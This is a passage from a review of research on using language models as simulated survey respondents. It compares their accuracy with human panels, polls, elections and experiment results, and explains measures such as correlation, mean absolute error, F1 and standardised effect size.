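| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, abilities and preferences thus added nothing detectable to the accuracy that 14 demographic facts had achieved. They did raise the correlation, though only to about 0.20. (The correlation without any personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

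Twins can rank people more accurately while the size of their errors stays the same, as with the difficulty of exam items. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 are each off by one point, and so are twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair puts the two people in the right order.

The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, but the choice of model made little difference. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Correlations tended to be higher for questions about thinking skills and technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer looks more respectable than another.

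Much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves, because the participants' histories, like the eleven facts about each Lithuanian employee, contain only limited information about the answers to be predicted. For 106 of the outcomes, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' full histories and answers to the new question, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new question, matched the correlation this model reached with about 180 people, but only the accuracy it reached with about 75.

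### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors and named five:

- *Insufficient individuation*: the twins differed too little from one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes, or 94 per cent.
- *Stereotyping*: twins with the full history answered much like twins with only demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the two was 0.13, while the full twins differed from the real people by 0.25.
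- *Representation bias*: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias*: the twins trusted other people more than the participants did, and they also looked more kindly on technology. They were readier to accept hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- *Hyper-rationality*: the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with correct answers they tended to show perfect knowledge.

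The simulated twins showed a strong tendency to stay with a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new version of it. This suggests that they reproduced the published result rather than the human habit behind it.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it appears. When the panel in the original data set answered the test questions a second time, their answers differed from their first ones by about 0.18 on average. Two sets of answers from one language model lack most of this inconsistency, so they will tend to be closer to each other than to the people's answers, even if the model doesn't rely on stereotypes.

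Reduced spread is not always a fault. Suppose a forecaster wants the smallest possible squared error for each person. The best forecasts then have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{forecast}} = r\,\sigma_{\text{human}}$$

where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and answers. If *r* is 0.2, good forecasts should vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, because a cautious forecaster stays near the average when the information is poor. The same forecasts make a bad sample, since they contain hardly any of the people with unusual views. A researcher who wants a realistic population has to accept larger errors about individuals.

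The 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study measured many of the same distortions in its own twins. Including both interview and survey answers in the prompt raised the standard deviation of GSS answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the human value. It also lowered the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Twins given both kinds of answers agreed more often with the person they simulated (73 per cent) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64 per cent), whereas twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with that simulation. Seven of the eight distortions shrank by roughly half, but hyper-rationality in the economic games did not shrink.

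### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Two studies from 2026 gave models much shorter histories and controlled how closely the known answers related to the missing ones. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a 2024 telephone survey of 1,206 Taiwanese voters. Each person's prompt contained five demographic facts, the answers to 28 questions, and the overall percentages for each option. Three open models then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28.

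The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 52.1 per cent of the answers exactly right without any training on Taiwanese respondents. Always choosing the most common answer got 46.6 per cent right, and a random forest (a conventional prediction method) trained on about 960 of the respondents got 58.3 per cent. Ku and colleagues describe the language model as reaching roughly 90 per cent of the random forest's accuracy. As with Park and colleagues' ratio, always choosing the most common answer would already reach 80 per cent. Qwen closed a little under half of the gap between that baseline and the random forest.

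Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The three models averaged 67 per cent on which party a person thought would best improve welfare, an opinion closely tied to party loyalty, but 23 per cent on where the person stood between independence and unification with China. The second question had eleven options, which made exact matches harder, but the random forest still got 56 per cent. Ku and colleagues wondered whether safety training made the models evasive on this subject, but removing that training improved accuracy in one case and reduced it in another.

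The random forest's answers also varied less than real people's, with a standard deviation averaging 72 per cent of the human value, compared with 84 per cent for Qwen. This fits the equation above and shows that variance compression is not unique to language models.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, reused data from the panel of 2,058 Americans. They gave a model one person's answers to a single questionnaire, such as one on empathy, and had it fill in a different one, such as one on the need for uniqueness. They did this for 40 people and 139 combinations of questionnaires, using three open models. For each combination, they compared the correlation between the two questionnaires in the simulated data with that in the full panel.

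The simulated correlations matched the pattern of the human ones fairly well. Across the 139 combinations, the two sets correlated at 0.70 to 0.73, and the simulated correlations had the right sign in 83 to 87 per cent of cases. Their size was much less accurate, with average errors of 0.19 to 0.32. In the largest group, 75 combinations of distantly related questionnaires, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15. Guessing the group's average every time would therefore have given an average error of at most 0.15, while the models' errors were between 0.19 and 0.30. Some of the models' error is due to chance, because each simulated correlation is based on only 40 people.

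The order of the questionnaires also mattered, although a correlation in human data is the same in both directions. For Qwen 3.8, empathy and conscientiousness correlated at 0.63 when empathy came first and at −0.41 in the reverse order.

Predictions for individuals were far weaker than these relations between questionnaires. The simulated scores correlated with the same people's real scores at only 0.15 to 0.21. When Llama 3.1 received fourteen questionnaires instead of one, the correlation averaged 0.42. It reached 0.82 on a conscientiousness scale, for which the prompt included very similar Big Five items, but was only 0.03 on a scale about wanting the best possible option. On ten of the thirteen scales that allowed a comparison, the most useful single questionnaire predicted scores better than all fourteen together. Accuracy apparently depends on whether the prompt includes items similar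 to those being predicted.

### Why some twins look so much better than others

Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for the Big Five in 2024, and Peng and colleagues reported one of 0.20 for their outcomes. The two figures measure different things because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the first was calculated across the questions or traits within each person, and the second across people for each question.

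The Big Five illustrate the difference. In the Twin-2K-500 panel, the average scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness round to 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4. Suppose every twin has exactly these scores. Of two invented participants, Fay scores 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4, and Gus scores 4, 5, 3, 2 and 4. Across the five traits, Fay correlates with her twin at 0.88 and Gus with his at 0.48, because most people are more agreeable than neurotic. But the twins are identical, so they cannot show that Gus is more outgoing than Fay. This probably explains how demographic facts alone could give a correlation of 0.73 in the 2026 version while predicting trait scores no better than the sample average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with average error. In its tests of Big Five profiles inferred from people's own writing, many models with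 low average error stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

The comparisons with demographic twins differ too. Park and colleagues' demographic prompts contained only a few facts, such as age, gender, race and political ideology. Peng and colleagues' contained 14, including income, education, religion and employment, so a longer history had less to add. Peng and colleagues also gave partial credit, which narrows the differences between methods, so an improvement from 0.746 to 0.748 on their scale is not directly comparable with one from 60 to 69 per cent in exact matches.

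The format of the information matters less. Interviews and survey answers worked equally well in Park and colleagues' later test. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote the Twin-2K-500 histories as profiles of each person's background, decision-making and standards of judgement, which improved performance by just over one percentage point.

The largest real difference is probably how far the new questions are from the old ones. The GSS asks about work, family, religion and class, which also come up when people tell their life stories. Peng and colleagues' studies asked about situations the panel had never discussed. The same contrast appears within that panel, where the average correlation was 0.42 for a missing personality or values questionnaire and 0.20 for the new outcomes. The questionnaires also have an advantage because their scores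 average many items.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found still higher correlations using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They gave three small open models up to 766 facts and answers about each of 500 people, then tested the models on 183 questions drawn at random from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, compared with 0.30 when the same model had only demographic facts. Qwen 3's answers varied about as much as the human ones.

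They suggest that the German panel contains more information about individuals than the American one, but the choice of questions is a simpler explanation. Most of the test questions concerned matters such as jobs, housing, income and migration, and only seven of the 183 were classed as attitudes, values and personality. A person's working hours follow fairly closely from other facts about their employment, while little that a survey has already recorded would predict their willingness to share a news article.

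## Tests against public opinion surveys in 2026

The most obvious commercial use of silicon samples is to simulate a whole public, and several polling organisations tested this against their own data in 2026. The best known of them, the Pew Research Center, does not use simulated respondents in its surveys. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

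In September 2026, Pew published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Smith and colleagues (2026) created digital twins by giving language models profiles of people, then compared the twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins erred by exaggerating the differences between demographic groups and making some answers nearly universal.

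A test like this needs a trustworthy human survey. Pew Research Center draws people at random from a list of all American home addresses and first contacts them by post. People cannot volunteer, which keeps out those who would sign up in bad faith.

Much of the other evidence comes from Verasight and Prolific, which sell access to human respondents and would lose business if simulated ones worked well. This is a reason to read their conclusions with some caution. But Verasight has published its prompt, question wordings and the error for each question, including results that favour the simulation.

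Verasight measures accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and human percentages across the answer options:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s_k - h_k|$$

Here *K* is the number of options, and $s_k$ and $h_k$ are the percentages of simulated and real respondents who choose option *k*. Suppose 40 per cent of people approve of a policy, 55 per cent disapprove and 5 per cent don't know, while the simulated figures are 42, 58 and 0. The gaps are 2, 3 and 5 points, so the error is 3.3 points.

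### How errors cancel in the total

In its first study, from 2025, Verasight polled 1,500 American adults and had language models answer as personas based on each of them. GPT-4o-mini's estimate of overall approval of President Trump was off by about four points. The average error was larger for the main demographic groups, at about 8 points, and reached 15 points for Black adults, according to findings quoted by FlowingData. Futurism reports that the model greatly overestimated how many Black adults disapproved of Trump.

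The model's predictions of individual answers were even less accurate. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the model predicted approval for about 20 per cent of the people who disapproved of Trump. Because it still overstated disapproval overall, it must have made the opposite error for an even larger number of people.

The error in a total is the weighted sum of the errors in the groups:

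$$e_{\text{total}} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

where $w_g$ is a group's share of the population and $e_g$ is its error, positive if the simulated percentage is too high and negative if it is too low. Errors with opposite signs cancel. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages who support a policy:

| Group | Share of population | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
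| Democrats | 40% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Republicans | 40% | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Independents | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both simulations get the total exactly right, but each is off by 15 points for each party. Simulation A understates the difference between the parties, and Simulation B overstates it. A researcher who checked only the total could not tell either simulation from an accurate poll.

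Pew's twins made the same kind of error as Simulation B. Morris and colleagues found the pattern of Simulation A in their most elaborate attempt, a system called THESEUS. Its average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated Republicans leaned too little to the right and the simulated Democrats too little to the left.

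The way they built the respondents may explain this. They drew 1,000 people from census records, which contain no political information. They used separate statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 earlier interviews, to give each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. If they also assigned each characteristic independently of the others, some simulated Democrats would be conservatives who had voted for Trump, a combination that is rare in reality. Such mixtures would pull a party's answers towards the middle even if GPT-5.4, the language model that answered the questions, responded perfectly to every profile. Race and age came directly from the census, and the errors for these were smaller, mostly in the high single digits.

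*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from health and crime to politics and values. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They tended to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so no single correction would work for all of them.

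Ratto also tested the models against a baseline that many studies leave out, which assumes that groups do not differ and gives each one the average answer of the whole survey. This baseline was more accurate than the models' answers for the separate groups. The models were least accurate about racial and ethnic minorities and about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, so the method seems weakest for many of the people whom ordinary surveys struggle to reach.

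### Familiar questions and new ones

THESEUS did very well on two questions that pollsters ask constantly and badly on several others:

| Question | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
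| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Taxes, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Even a real poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people will typically miss the true percentage by about 1.3 points through chance alone if half the population holds the opinion. Morris and colleagues estimated this chance error for each question by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from their own interviews. THESEUS's error was close to the chance error on the first two questions. But pollsters have little need to simulate answers to those questions, because the model may have learned them from thousands of published polls.

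The strike in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model had only the question's description of it. Recency does not explain all the errors, though, since the error was nearly nine points on statehood for Washington, D.C., an old issue, and under five on the recent operations in Iran. People's views of a president's war probably follow party lines, whereas how much they have heard about a news story depends on other things. With only 16 questions, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Morris and colleagues' view that THESEUS works when party, ideology and past vote largely determine the answer.

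The results were worse when most of the questions were not about politics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) asked pollsters and market researchers for questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each person. The personas included party, ideology and 2024 vote. Across 52 single-answer questions, the average error was 14.5 points. This is very large because the questions had 305 options in total, so the average option attracted only 17 per cent of people.

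Politics had the smallest error of the six subjects, 12.1 points, and health care the largest, 23.4. The model came within four points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable and on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. It was off by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care and by 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. A persona's party is much more useful for predicting interest in the theme park than for predicting how a doctor once treated the person.

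Morris and Leff also found that when one option was ten points more popular than another among people, it was on average only 8.2 points more popular in the simulation. They conclude that the model spreads its answers too evenly when it is uncertain. That seems to contradict Pew's finding about nearly universal answers, but the gap can also shrink when the simulated respondents are unanimous on every question. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions, and the model gives every simulated respondent the majority's answer on 55 of them and the minority's answer on the other 45. The 60 per cent options then get 55 per cent on average and the 40 per cent options get 45, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to ten.

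The simulated respondents did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the main analysis. The simulated respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options in these questions, including one that 40 per cent of people chose.

Election results can be used to test simulated respondents without relying on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races from November 2026. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Moving one point of the vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so these figures correspond to errors of about four and three points in each candidate's share. The simulation was not far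 behind the polls, but this kind of question suits it unusually well.

### More information about each person

A fuller description of each person should help if thin personas were the main problem. Verasight's second study added each person's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs, told the model to reason step by step, and used the newer GPT-5. The estimate of the congressional vote improved most with all this information, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and the answers on immigration remained far off.

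For THESEUS, step-by-step reasoning lowered the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Adding a briefing on current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national opinion it described. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces only chance error and most of the error here was systematic.

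The researchers also specified in the prompt how often people say "don't know", for example 2 to 5 per cent of the time about presidential approval and 18 to 35 per cent about less familiar policies such as statehood. In the first study, the simulated respondents had almost never given this answer. The instruction may well make a poll look more realistic, but the percentages come from the pollster's experience rather than from the model, and they would be hard to supply for an unfamiliar subject.

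Morris and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the remaining 6.6-point error came from the language model. The political attitudes they had assigned to the census records missed the real distributions by 3.6 points on average, and they attribute the other 3.0 points to the model. This subtraction is doubtful because the 3.6 points were measured on different questions, and an error in someone's assigned party can have a large effect on one opinion and none on another.

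The Prolific study varied the amount of personal information more systematically. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters and also had an AI interview them. They then tried to reproduce the results in several ways, the simplest of which was to ask a model for the overall percentages without describing any respondents.

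Simulating all 996 people from demographic facts produced roughly three times the error of that single request, because the personas kept giving the stereotypical answer for their group. Adding the interview transcripts restored about half of the missing variation, but the result was still less accurate than the single request. Interviews did make the twins of Park and colleagues more accurate, but their test was scored on how well the twins matched individuals, not on percentages for the whole sample.

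Asking each persona for the probability of every option, instead of one answer, cut the error by 35 to 48 per cent. If that reduction applies to the demographic personas, their error was still 1.5 to 2 times that of the single request. Statistical reweighting did not remove the remaining error. No method came as close to the human survey as a second sample of people did.

González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, found no consistent benefit from political information either. They simulated the 1,482 people whom a Chilean research centre had interviewed face to face in 2024. They first had thirteen models rate the country's economic situation, once with only demographic facts about each person and once with the person's ideology and interest in politics added. With the political facts, the share of correct answers rose in five models, fell in seven and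 stayed the same in one. It was between 44 and 55 per cent throughout.

### When everyone gives the commonest answer

González-Bustamante and colleagues then tested four of the models on 16 questions and reported excellent results on trust in institutions. The highest score was for trust in political parties, where GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94.0 per cent of people's answers, with an F1-score of 0.911.

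The F1-score combines two proportions for each answer. Precision is the share of simulated respondents giving that answer whose real counterparts gave it too. Recall is the share of real people giving it whose simulated counterparts did the same. For each answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and the overall score is an average weighted by how many people gave each answer.

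Now suppose that 94 per cent of the Chileans gave the commonest answer, presumably some form of distrust, and that every simulated Chilean gave it as well:

| | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 94% | 100% |
| Any other answer | 6% | 0% |

For the most common answer, precision is 0.94 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.969. F1 is zero for every other answer. The weighted average is therefore 0.94 × 0.969, or 0.911, which is the published score. The average precision would be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, which also matches the published figure. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for trust in Congress fit the same calculation, with 89.3 per cent of people giving the most common answer.

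These models therefore almost certainly gave every Chilean persona the same answer. They earned the study's best scores without distinguishing between individuals, and none of the simulated respondents trusted the parties. The same problem arises with Pew questions that nearly everyone answered the same way.

The choice of measure can hide this failure. Andrew Gordon, the first author of the Prolific study, noted that the method worst at reproducing the percentages was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. If people split 45, 30 and 25 per cent among three options and 95 per cent of the simulated respondents choose the first, the simulation correctly identifies the most popular option but overstates its support by 50 percentage points.

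The scores were lower on questions where Chileans disagreed more. Compared with the question about the current economy, GPT-4o-mini's F1-score was 40 points higher for trust in parties, but 13 points lower for the country's economic prospects and 18 points lower for whether democracy is always preferable to authoritarian rule.

González-Bustamante and colleagues looked for bias by calculating GPT-4o-mini's scores separately for men, women, urban residents, rural residents and four age groups, which gave 128 combinations of question and group. The only significant difference was that people aged 45 to 59 scored 3.4 points higher than those aged 18 to 29. This does not necessarily mean that the model simulated middle-aged Chileans better, because if it gives nearly everyone the same answer, a group's score depends mainly on how many of its real members agree with that answer. The researchers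 did not test for differences by education or social class. In Ratto's North American data, less education and lower incomes were among the characteristics associated with larger errors.

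## Forecasting the results of survey experiments

Polls estimate how many people hold an opinion, while survey experiments estimate how much a message changes it. The researcher divides participants at random into groups, shows each group a different text and then asks everyone the same questions. Because the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, a difference between their average answers comes from the texts or from chance. Researchers call this difference the treatment effect.

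Suppose that 1,000 people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. Half of them first read an article about wildfires, and their average rating is 52. The other half first read about something unrelated, and their average is 49, so the estimated effect of the article is 3 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the standardised effect is 3/25, or 0.12, which researchers can compare with effects measured on other scales. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so even with 1,000 people the experiment can't rule out that the article had no effect.

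In a simulation, the same personas can read both articles, so any error that is equal in both groups disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Simulated averages of 62 and 59 would overstate support for the tax by 10 points but still give the correct effect of 3 points. A model could therefore predict the results of experiments well even if it estimates poll results poorly.

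### Seventy American experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a language model can forecast the results of survey experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. They had GPT-4 answer as a varied sample of Americans after each experiment's text, and compared the simulated effects with the measured ones.

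The predicted and measured effects were strongly correlated. The usually quoted figure of 0.85 comes from the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. This means that the predictions account for about 72 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. Chance error in the human experiments lowers the correlation, so the predictions probably correlate even more strongly with the true effects.

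Human forecasters provide a useful comparison. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. That is a high standard, as the pooled guesses about correlations between personality items showed. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. If two forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

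$$\sigma^2_{\text{average}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the error variance. The gain from combining human and GPT-4 forecasts thus suggests that the two made partly different mistakes.

An earlier test on a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions gave a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so findings about that model are a poor guide to its successors.

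GPT-4 might have reproduced published results from its training data instead of predicting them. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were not yet published or online when its training data ended. The correlation was still high for these studies, which is good evidence against memorization as the main explanation. It was also high for leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This matters because, as Bickley points out, a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, and other researchers then cannot repeat the work.

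Predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though Bickley reports some differences, with greater accuracy for white and Republican samples. The result for Republicans is surprising because the digital twins in the Pew study had especially large errors for them. Both results can be true, since Bickley's concerns the effects of messages and Pew's concerns the level of opinion.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate than their order. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of around two according to Bickley.

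A correlation across 70 experiments also does not show how well a model can choose between messages on one subject. A model could achieve a fairly high correlation across subjects just by predicting which opinions are easier to change. A megastudy, which compares many treatments on the same outcome, is a harder test. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although pooled expert forecasts did no better.

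### Direct forecasts of field experiments

Field experiments test treatments in ordinary life, such as a tutoring programme in schools or a reminder to take medicine, and often measure what people do rather than what they say. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested how well the models predicted the results of 276 field experiments. The predictions were about 78 per cent accurate, according to *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple rule, such as always predicting that the treatment works, would have been right.

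In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) provides newer and more detailed evidence by asking models to forecast treatment effects directly, without simulating respondents. The models read the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments. They had no web access, and each model forecast results only for studies whose results became public after its reported knowledge cutoff.

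For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was the end of April 2026, this left 339 effects from 20 papers. The median error was 0.054 standard deviations. Errors of that size sound tiny, but many treatment effects are tiny too, so simple rules provide the fairer standard. Forecasting the average effect found in the other papers had a median error of 0.092. The table gives the mean squared error, which puts extra weight on large misses, for the same 339 effects:

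| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect in any study | 0.0507 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0463 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0350 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0307 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0286 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0236 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0218 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 57 per cent lower than the error from predicting no effect. Vivalt estimates that about 19 per cent of the remaining error came from chance error in the studies themselves, which no forecaster could have avoided. The two strongest models were also the most accurate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, by contrast, found no improvement across releases when models played employees.

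Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 80.5 to 82.3 per cent of the effects, and for GPT-5.1 they contained 72.7 per cent. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width of the range was a useful guide to which forecasts to distrust.

On average the forecasts were also about the right size, whereas GPT-4's simulated Americans had exaggerated effects roughly twofold. Asking a model for an effect directly may avoid some of the exaggeration that comes from simulating individual answers, just as asking for percentages directly often worked better than simulating a whole sample in the polling studies. But the two studies used different experiments and models released years apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the method.

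The selection of studies probably made the models' forecasts more accurate. Researchers who write detailed plans may run the most predictable studies, and within each group of economics registrations, Vivalt found smaller errors for longer plans. The models wrote 9,922 forecasting questions from the plans, but only 673 had results that matched closely enough and could be put on a common scale. A few papers with unusual results accounted for much of the error. Vivalt considers forecasts more credible when they are recorded before the results exist, and is working on such a test.

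The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of silicon samples but calls language models "excellent" for prediction. In Recht's view, the academic disputes are about measurement. A poll is supposed to find out what people think, which requires asking them. A forecast of an election or an experiment can use any method, because it only has to match an outcome observed later.

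### Replications of psychology experiments

Other researchers repeat published psychology experiments with language models as participants and check whether the original findings reappear. Cui and colleagues did this for 154 experiments with GPT-4. According to Panfilova and colleagues, the replications recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, and the effect sizes were distorted. A main effect is the average effect of a treatment. An interaction means that the effect depends on something else, such as the participant's sex or a second treatment.

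*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites two reports by Cui and colleagues, which give ranges of 73 to 81 per cent for main effects and 46 to 63 per cent for interactions. It adds that the simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, that some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect, and that results were sensitive to topics such as race and gender.

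When a simulation exaggerates effects, its results are more likely to be statistically significant. This helps it to "recover" real findings, but it also makes false discoveries more likely where people show hardly any effect. A recovery rate calculated only from human studies that found significant effects leaves out these false discoveries.

The gap between main effects and interactions is even wider in media research. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reproduced 84 of 111 main effects, again 76 per cent, but only 6 of 22 interactions, or 27 per cent. Replications with human participants also fail more often for interactions, partly because the original studies were too small to establish them. Some of the failures may therefore be due to errors in the published findings rather than in the simulation.

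Classic experiments are also a weaker test than the unpublished ones in the *Nature* study, because a model may have already learned their results, as Peng and colleagues' twins apparently had. Success in some experiments does not guarantee success in the next, which is why Hullman and colleagues object to treating simulated and human participants as interchangeable.

With older models, some replications failed before anyone could compare the effects. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had GPT-3.5 take part in studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world had repeated published psychology experiments. On some questions GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, which made several of the studies impossible to analyse. The formula for a standardised effect shows why:

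$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages of the two groups, and *s* is the standard deviation within them. If every simulated participant gives the same answer, the difference between the averages and *s* are both zero, so *d* is undefined. If the answers vary only slightly, *d* can be calculated, but even a small difference between the averages can make it very large.

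### Order, size and interactions

A simulation can rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong, as with the difficulty of exam items. If four articles raise support for the carbon tax by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points and a simulation predicts twice as much for each, the correlation between predicted and actual effects is perfect, but the average error is 3 points. Predicting 3 points for every article would halve the error but wouldn't show which articles were more persuasive.

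To rank the articles by effect, a model mainly has to recognise which text gives readers a stronger or more relevant reason to change their answer. The size of the effect also depends on how carefully people read, how firmly they already hold their views and how much they have heard before. Many participants skim, whereas a language model processes the whole text immediately before it answers. This difference is one plausible reason why simulated effects are too large.

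In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, GPT-4o digital twins built from two-hour interviews took part in five published experiments, and the median simulated effect was 3.3 times the human one. In one experiment the simulated effect was *d* = 2.99. If answers follow a bell curve, two groups that far apart overlap by only about 13 per cent, and a short text rarely separates people that much. In four of the experiments, about a third of the exaggeration came from the narrower spread of the simulated answers, and the rest from larger differences between the averages. The simulated and human effects correlated at 0.68, but with only five experiments the confidence interval ran from −0.50 to 0.98.

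The exaggeration seems to vary between studies, with a factor of 2 in one and 3.3 in another, and it also varies between models, so researchers can't correct for it by dividing every forecast by the same number. *LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on a mathematics task and a social judgement task. All three got the direction of the human effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the actual size. A correction factor therefore has to come from comparing the same model's forecasts with human results for similar treatments.

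Interactions are harder to predict because the simulation must get the differences between effects right. Suppose the wildfire article raises support by 5 points among Democrats and by 1 point among Republicans, with equal numbers of each. The main effect is 3 points and the interaction is 4. A simulation in which both parties move by 3 points gets the main effect exactly right but shows no interaction. Such errors are likely, given how often language models misjudged group differences in the studies by Bisbee and colleagues and by Ratto.

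The human benchmark is also less certain for interactions. With 1,000 participants split evenly by article and by party, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the main effect and 3.2 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many participants. It is therefore harder to tell which is wrong when a simulated interaction disagrees with a published one.

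### Choosing treatments to test on people

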